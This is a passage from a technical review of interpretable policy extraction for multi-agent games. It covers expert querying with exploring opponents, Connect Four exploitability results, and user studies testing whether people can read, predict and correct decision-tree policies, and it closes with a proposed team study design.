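The full formula adds one such ratio for each player. In the example, an opponent can force a situation that occurs in 2% of ordinary games, so the ratio is 1/0.02 = 50. The bound on the Nash gap is proportional to $C/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded games, so a ratio of 50 requires 2,500 times as many games as a ratio of 1 for the same guarantee. If the situation never appears in the records, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Freihaut and colleagues prove that in this case every method that learns only from recorded games fails in some game, even with unlimited records and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

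A copy can still fail against new opponents even when the expert was recorded against a wide range of sensible ones. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, demonstrate this with a game of three states. From the first state, player 2 chooses whether to go to the second, where nothing happens, or to the third, where the players play a small guessing game. Under optimal play, the guessing game is worth 1 to player 1, so a sensible player 2 never goes there. The records therefore contain no example of the expert playing it as player 1. If the copy plays it badly, player 2 can profit by entering the third state.

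An expert that answers questions can fill such gaps, and in policy extraction the network can play that part. The methods differ in how they choose the situations to ask about:

| Method | Where it queries the expert | Queries needed if the permitted Nash gap is halved |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | In games against a best response to the current copy | 16 times as many |
| MURMAIL | In games against an opponent that seeks out differences between copy and expert | 256 times as many |
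| MAIL-WARM | In states that an exploring opponent has learned to reach | 4 times as many |

MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL come from the first of these two papers and MAIL-WARM from the second. The figures describe how the theoretical guarantees scale, not measured running times. MAIL-BRO also assumes that another program supplies the best response. Tang and colleagues' query method, BLADES, has to go through every possible deviation, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

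DAgger, VIPER and the team methods built on them also query the expert, but only in situations that come up against the opponents in their training games. None of them uses an opponent that deliberately seeks out unfamiliar situations. An engineer could add one to some of the games that produce the data without changing how the trees are fitted.

The benefit is less certain for small trees than the theory suggests, because the guarantees assume that the copy can represent the expert's policy, and a small tree usually can't. A small tree may have to use some of its splits for situations that only a hostile opponent would bring about, and then play worse in ordinary games. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely such an opponent is.

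### An exploring opponent in Connect Four

Viano and colleagues tried this kind of data collection on Connect Four. The expert was a perfect solver that played first and so could always force a win. They trained a network to play against it and reach unfamiliar positions, with no reward for winning. They recorded the solver's move in every position that came up, then fitted a copy to the records by plain imitation. For comparison, they fitted another copy to ordinary expert games. They tested both copies against an approximate best response and against solvers with five levels of added randomness. The table gives the copies' win rates.

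| Opponent | Copy from ordinary games | Copy from exploring games |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, noise level 5 (most random) | 54% | 97% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |

The solver would have won all of these games. The ordinary copy did badly even against the most random opponent, and exploration helped at every level of randomness. This is strong evidence that the choice of opponents for the training games matters. Even with exploration, the copy was not safe, since it failed to win in 79% of its games against the approximate best response. Both copies were neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much a readable copy would gain from exploration.

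Training an opponent to explore takes extra work, and one that moves at random may be enough. In a small grid game, Viano and colleagues found that a random opponent produced slightly better data than the trained explorer. In another game, an opponent could exploit the copy only in a state reached by a single sequence of moves, which random play would find about once in 128 attempts. In that game, the trained explorer reduced the copy's exploitability to zero, while random play had difficulty reaching the state.

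## Testing whether people can understand the copy

Games against new opponents test how well a copy plays, but they don't show whether people can understand it. Researchers use three kinds of evidence for that. Proxies are quantities a computer can measure without readers, such as the number of tests in a decision tree. In comprehension tasks, people use what they have read, for example to predict the agent's next move or repair a fault. Performance tests check whether people who have read a policy play better themselves or work better with the agent. A short tree can still confuse readers, and readers who answer every question correctly may be too slow to use the tree during a game.

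### Proxies without readers

Most work on extracting policies for teams relies on proxies and doesn't test whether people understand the result. Milani and colleagues limit the depth of their trees, and RGMDT's experiments compare methods at equal numbers of leaves. Chen and colleagues evaluate HYDRAVIPER by return and running time. They argue that people who supervise agents need to correct bad behaviour and try again quickly, but no person reads or corrects a tree in their experiments. Their evidence that small trees are easier to understand is a user study by Silva and colleagues, in which 15 people read policies for balancing a pole.

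Kohler and colleagues compared their two proxies, computation time and program size, with the user studies that favoured trees over equations. Only computation time consistently gives the same ranking as the studies. The studies also used classifiers, for tasks such as predicting what a protein does, rather than policies for games.

Before Kohler and colleagues rewrote the policies as plain Python, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements regardless of how many parameters they had. That contradicts user studies in which people rated models of different sizes differently. A proxy can therefore fail because of how the code is written.

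Kohler and colleagues also found that a solver could verify networks faster when the networks scored as more readable on their proxies. This result relates two computer measurements, so it gives little evidence about whether people can understand the networks. Another proxy, which they attribute to Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2024), uses a language model's attempt to explain a policy written as a program. Kohler and colleagues consider it too slow for large experiments. Another weakness is that a good language model may easily follow a program that most readers could not understand.

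Proxies are still useful for ruling copies out. For example, a team of trees with 8,000 tests is clearly too long to read, so it doesn't need a user study. A good score only means that a copy is worth testing with people.

### Tracing a tree and predicting an agent

The study that Chen and colleagues cite is in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019). Each of the 15 participants received a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network, all for the pole-balancing task. For each policy, they worked out what the agent would do in five situations, then rated how readable and usable the policy was.

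The participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished sooner with both (p < 0.0001 in each case). The results cover ratings and times, but not how many predictions were correct. The network's weights had also been reduced to zeros and ones to spare the participants tedious arithmetic. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The real gap between trees and networks is therefore probably larger than the measured one.

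The task tests only whether people can trace a single decision with the policy in front of them. Someone could follow every branch correctly without understanding how the agent balances the pole. Silva and colleagues also trained the policies directly by reinforcement learning instead of copying them from a network. They trained another tree for a small StarCraft II task with three units. From their own reading of it, they concluded that the units attack often and never move in conflicting directions, but they didn't ask the participants about this tree.

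Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, asked harder questions. In their first experiment, 48 people watched recordings of a person and an artificial partner building a house together in the game Minecraft. Everyone saw about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: with no explanation, with a short phrase describing what the partner was doing, and with the partner's decision trees on screen, the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes, the recording stopped for multiple-choice questions of three types:

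- **Perception:** what is happening now?
- **Comprehension:** what can the partner do, and which features does it take into account?
- **Projection:** what will it do next, what would it do if the inputs were different, and what would have to change for it to take a more helpful action?

The explanations made no difference to perception, presumably because the video already showed what was happening. Both the phrase and the trees improved comprehension. Only the trees improved projection (p < 0.05), which is the best evidence so far that people predict an agent better when they read a tree as well as watch the agent.

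However, these trees had only four leaves each. The partner used two at a time, one to infer what the human was doing and one to choose its own action. The researchers also wrote the trees by hand, using features that people could recognise. An extracted tree with 16 leaves that tests the signs of relative positions might help much less.

### A score for mental effort

In *Mental Model Alignment*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to measure both understanding and what it takes to achieve it. They turn a trained network's recorded games into a behaviour tree, a structure often used in game programming. Some of its nodes run a series of steps in order, and others try a fallback when the first option fails. To find subgoals for the tree, their program hides one recorded step at a time and checks how much worse a second network then reconstructs the game. The step whose absence worsens the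 reconstruction most becomes a subgoal. The program then prunes the tree, aiming for about four levels because of a theory about the limits of working memory.

Ten people read explanations from this method and three others. After each explanation, they answered single-choice questions, which gave an understanding score. They then filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt, which gave a mental-effort score. Wan and colleagues divide the understanding score by the mental-effort score and call the result cost-effectiveness.

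| Explanation | Correct answers | Mental effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their behaviour tree | 85% | 40 | 2.13 |
| An earlier behaviour-tree method | 75% | 45 | 1.67 |
| Decision tree | 70% | 50 | 1.40 |
| Neural network trained on stored games | 65% | 60 | 1.08 |

The decision trees came from a method by Milani and colleagues, so this is a rare case of people answering questions about trees from that line of work. But here the trees played single-agent games. Although the paper's introduction lists multi-agent StarCraft II battles among its six test environments, all six in the experiments are Atari games: Pong, Freeway, Breakout, Space Invaders, Bowling and Boxing. StarCraft II appears only in a prose description of a strategy, in which units concentrate their fire, attack from several directions once too many have died, and finally scatter to save the survivors. The paper reports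 no scores for StarCraft II, and readers answered no questions about it.

The effort score measures how hard the reading felt, not how well the reader understood. An explanation can feel easy because it is clear or because the reader has missed the difficult part. Dividing accuracy by effort makes this problem worse. Suppose an explanation of Pong consists only of the sentence "the paddle usually follows the ball", and readers get half the questions right with an effort score of 20. Its ratio is 2.5, better than any in the table.

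The share of correct answers is more informative, but hard to interpret without the questions. People got 65% right about a neural network, which has no readable rules, so they must have answered many questions from general knowledge of the game, from the context they were given, or by guessing. Testing a group that received no explanation would have shown how much of the 85% came from the behaviour tree. The paper also doesn't report how much the ten people's scores varied, so the ten-point lead over the older behaviour trees could be due to chance.

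### Correcting the agent

Someone who can change a policy so that it plays better must have understood at least part of it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested this with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They recruited 50 people and assigned ten to each of five conditions:

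1. The partner used a decision tree, and people could edit it between rounds.
2. The partner's tree retrained itself for up to five minutes between rounds, and people could look at the result.
3. The tree stayed the same, and people could look at it.
4. The tree stayed the same, and people never saw it.
5. The partner was a neural network trained with many different partners.

Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the cooks to pass items across it. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more and were easier to make together.

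In the second kitchen, people who could edit the tree reached higher scores than people whose partner's tree never changed, whether or not the latter could see the tree (p < 0.05). They also improved from round to round, and people who already knew about decision trees improved more. In the kitchen with the barrier, editing brought no significant gain, although a few people who could edit the tree beat the best score of anyone who played with the network.

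The editing tool was an obstacle. Its usability scores averaged 58, with a standard deviation of almost 28, so some people found it easy and others could hardly use it. A failed correction can therefore mean that the reader didn't understand the tree or couldn't work the tool.

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets people make corrections in plain language. In the study, 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a program to drive a racing car. One group could teach it only by driving the car as a demonstration. The other group could also give instructions such as "slow down before turns", which a language model turned into the structure of the policy. They could then read an English summary of the resulting strategy. The second group's policies were more robust, and its members found the system no harder to use.

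This is encouraging for correction, but it doesn't show how much reading helped, because the group with the summary also had the instructions. The summary is written before training sets the policy's weights, so it can correctly list what the steering depends on and still be wrong about how strongly. An experiment to test reading would give both groups the instructions and only one the summary.

### Playing with a readable partner

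Conditions 3 and 4 of the Overcooked study are the cleanest test of whether reading a policy improves teamwork, because the partner used the same tree in both. Being able to see the tree did not measurably improve teamwork in either kitchen.

Trees may still be useful to teammates. With ten people per group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The pruned trees also had just two and three leaves, and a policy with a single test is so simple that people may have worked it out by watching.

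People who played with the neural network scored higher than everyone else in the kitchen with the barrier, and higher than all but the editing group in the other kitchen. The network was also better at the game than the trees. In simulations with their training partners, the network averaged 403 and 295 points in the two kitchens, while the trees averaged 315 and 171. A readable partner would have to improve the team's coordination a lot to make up for that difference.

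Reading a policy can even slow people down. In the second Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues, 30 people built the house themselves with the partner's help. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices according to how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the trees. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and did better with one tree on screen than with two. Yet people rated the partner as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its trees, so ratings alone would have suggested that the trees helped.

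The trees helped people predict the partner in the first experiment but did not speed up novices in the second. People have time to read a tree while watching a recording, but not while building a house. If the copy is meant to teach or to brief a teammate, people should study it before the game, as in the Overcooked study, and researchers should test them during play.

Studies of the card game Hanabi are sometimes cited in this debate, but they don't test whether people can understand a copy. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with SmartBot, a hand-written program, and three with a trained network designed to cooperate with strangers. The scores did not differ significantly (p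 = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that the players found the network unpredictable and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well.

The participants judged SmartBot by its behaviour, since they never read its rules and didn't know which partner they were playing with. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), SmartBot follows common human conventions, so people may have preferred it because it was familiar. An extracted tree that reproduces a network's strange conventions would be as unfamiliar to play with as the network itself, however short the tree was. Chen and colleagues cite the Hanabi study as evidence that people trust learned agents less even when those agents perform better, but learned agents did not perform better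 in that study.

More recent work still mostly measures preferences and scores. In a follow-up with 241 people, the 2025 paper on preferences found that the team's score predicted people's partner preferences less accurately than other measures did, such as how varied the partner's actions were. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, partly using data from 94 people who played Hanabi with a human, a rule-based program and a learned one.

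*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to readable policies. A language model writes two trees for an Overcooked agent, one that predicts what the partner will do and one that uses the prediction to choose the agent's action. People played with this agent and with two reduced versions, one whose action tree ignored the prediction and one that made no prediction. The full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens. With artificial partners, however, the version that ignored the prediction did better in six of ten settings, so someone testing only with artificial partners would have chosen a different version. The human test measured the team's reward, not how well people understood the trees, so the case for their readability rests on their explicit branches.

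### Two clear trees, one confusing team

None of these studies asked people to read the policies of several agents that act together, which is a different task. In an invented example, two defenders stand on a line with targets at 0 and 10. Each follows a tree with one test, which sends it to the target farther from its teammate, or to the left target if both are equally far. Anyone who reads this rule would expect the defenders to split up.

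If the two agents start at 2 and 8, they cover both targets. If they start at 2 and 3, both go right at first, but as soon as the one in front reaches 5, the other turns back, and they cover both targets. If both start at 2, each sees a teammate near the left target and goes right. They reach 5 together, step back to 4 together, and keep moving between 4 and 5 for the rest of the game without covering either target.

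Neither tree has a rule about getting stuck in the middle. The agents get stuck because they follow identical rules and react to each other at the same moment, step after step. To find the problem, a reader has to pick a starting position and play both trees forward. Larger trees have hundreds of pairs of leaves to consider, and a reader who checks one tree at a time tends to assume a sensible teammate, as IVIPER's training does. A separate prediction tree, like the Overcooked agent's, would help because a reader could compare each agent's predictions about its teammate with the teammate's actual tree.

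### A study for a team game

A test for teams therefore has to ask about joint outcomes as well as single moves. The two defenders in physical deception would be a good place to start, because the game is simple to explain and success depends on splitting up. Three groups of people would study the team for the same total time, say 20 minutes:

| Group | Material | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
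| Watchers | Recorded games | Shows what people learn without reading anything |
| One tree | Recorded games and the first defender's tree | Shows whether a tree helps people predict its own agent, and whether that is enough to predict the team |
| Both trees | Recorded games and both trees | Shows whether people can combine the two |

Afterwards, everyone would see the same set of situations, none of them from the recordings. For each one, they would predict the first and second defenders' moves and which targets the team will have covered ten steps later. Some questions should be about what would happen if an input were changed, like the projection questions in the Minecraft study.

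Half the test situations should end in success and half in failure. Otherwise, if the team covers both targets in 85% of games, someone who always predicts success will be right 85% of the time. The set should also include enough cases where the defenders' decisions depend on each other, since these may be rare in ordinary play.

The correct answers depend on what the copy is for. The recordings and the answers should both come from the trees if the trees will replace the networks, and from the networks if the trees are meant to explain them. In the second case, a reader who follows a tree perfectly will still be wrong wherever it disagrees with the network, so if the two agree on 80% of a defender's moves, that reader would get 80% right. Scoring the predictions against the tree too would show whether errors came from misreading the tree or from the tree's mismatch with the network.

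People should answer the questions first without the trees and then with them. The first round tests whether they have formed an idea of how the team plays, and the second tests whether they can trace a decision. They should also say how confident they are in each answer, since the Minecraft players liked the trees but didn't build faster.

The researchers could then set a repair task. They would change one leaf so that both defenders sometimes go to the same target, show everyone a few of the failures, and ask the readers of both trees to find the leaf and correct it. The repaired team would then play new games, including some against unfamiliar intruders, because a repair that fixes the failures shown may cause others. Finally, each participant could take over one defender and play beside the other to test teamwork.

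The study needs more people than most of those described here. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups requires about 36 people per group, or 108 across all three. With ten per group, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points. They should also use trees from several training runs, because a single pair might be unusually easy or hard to read.
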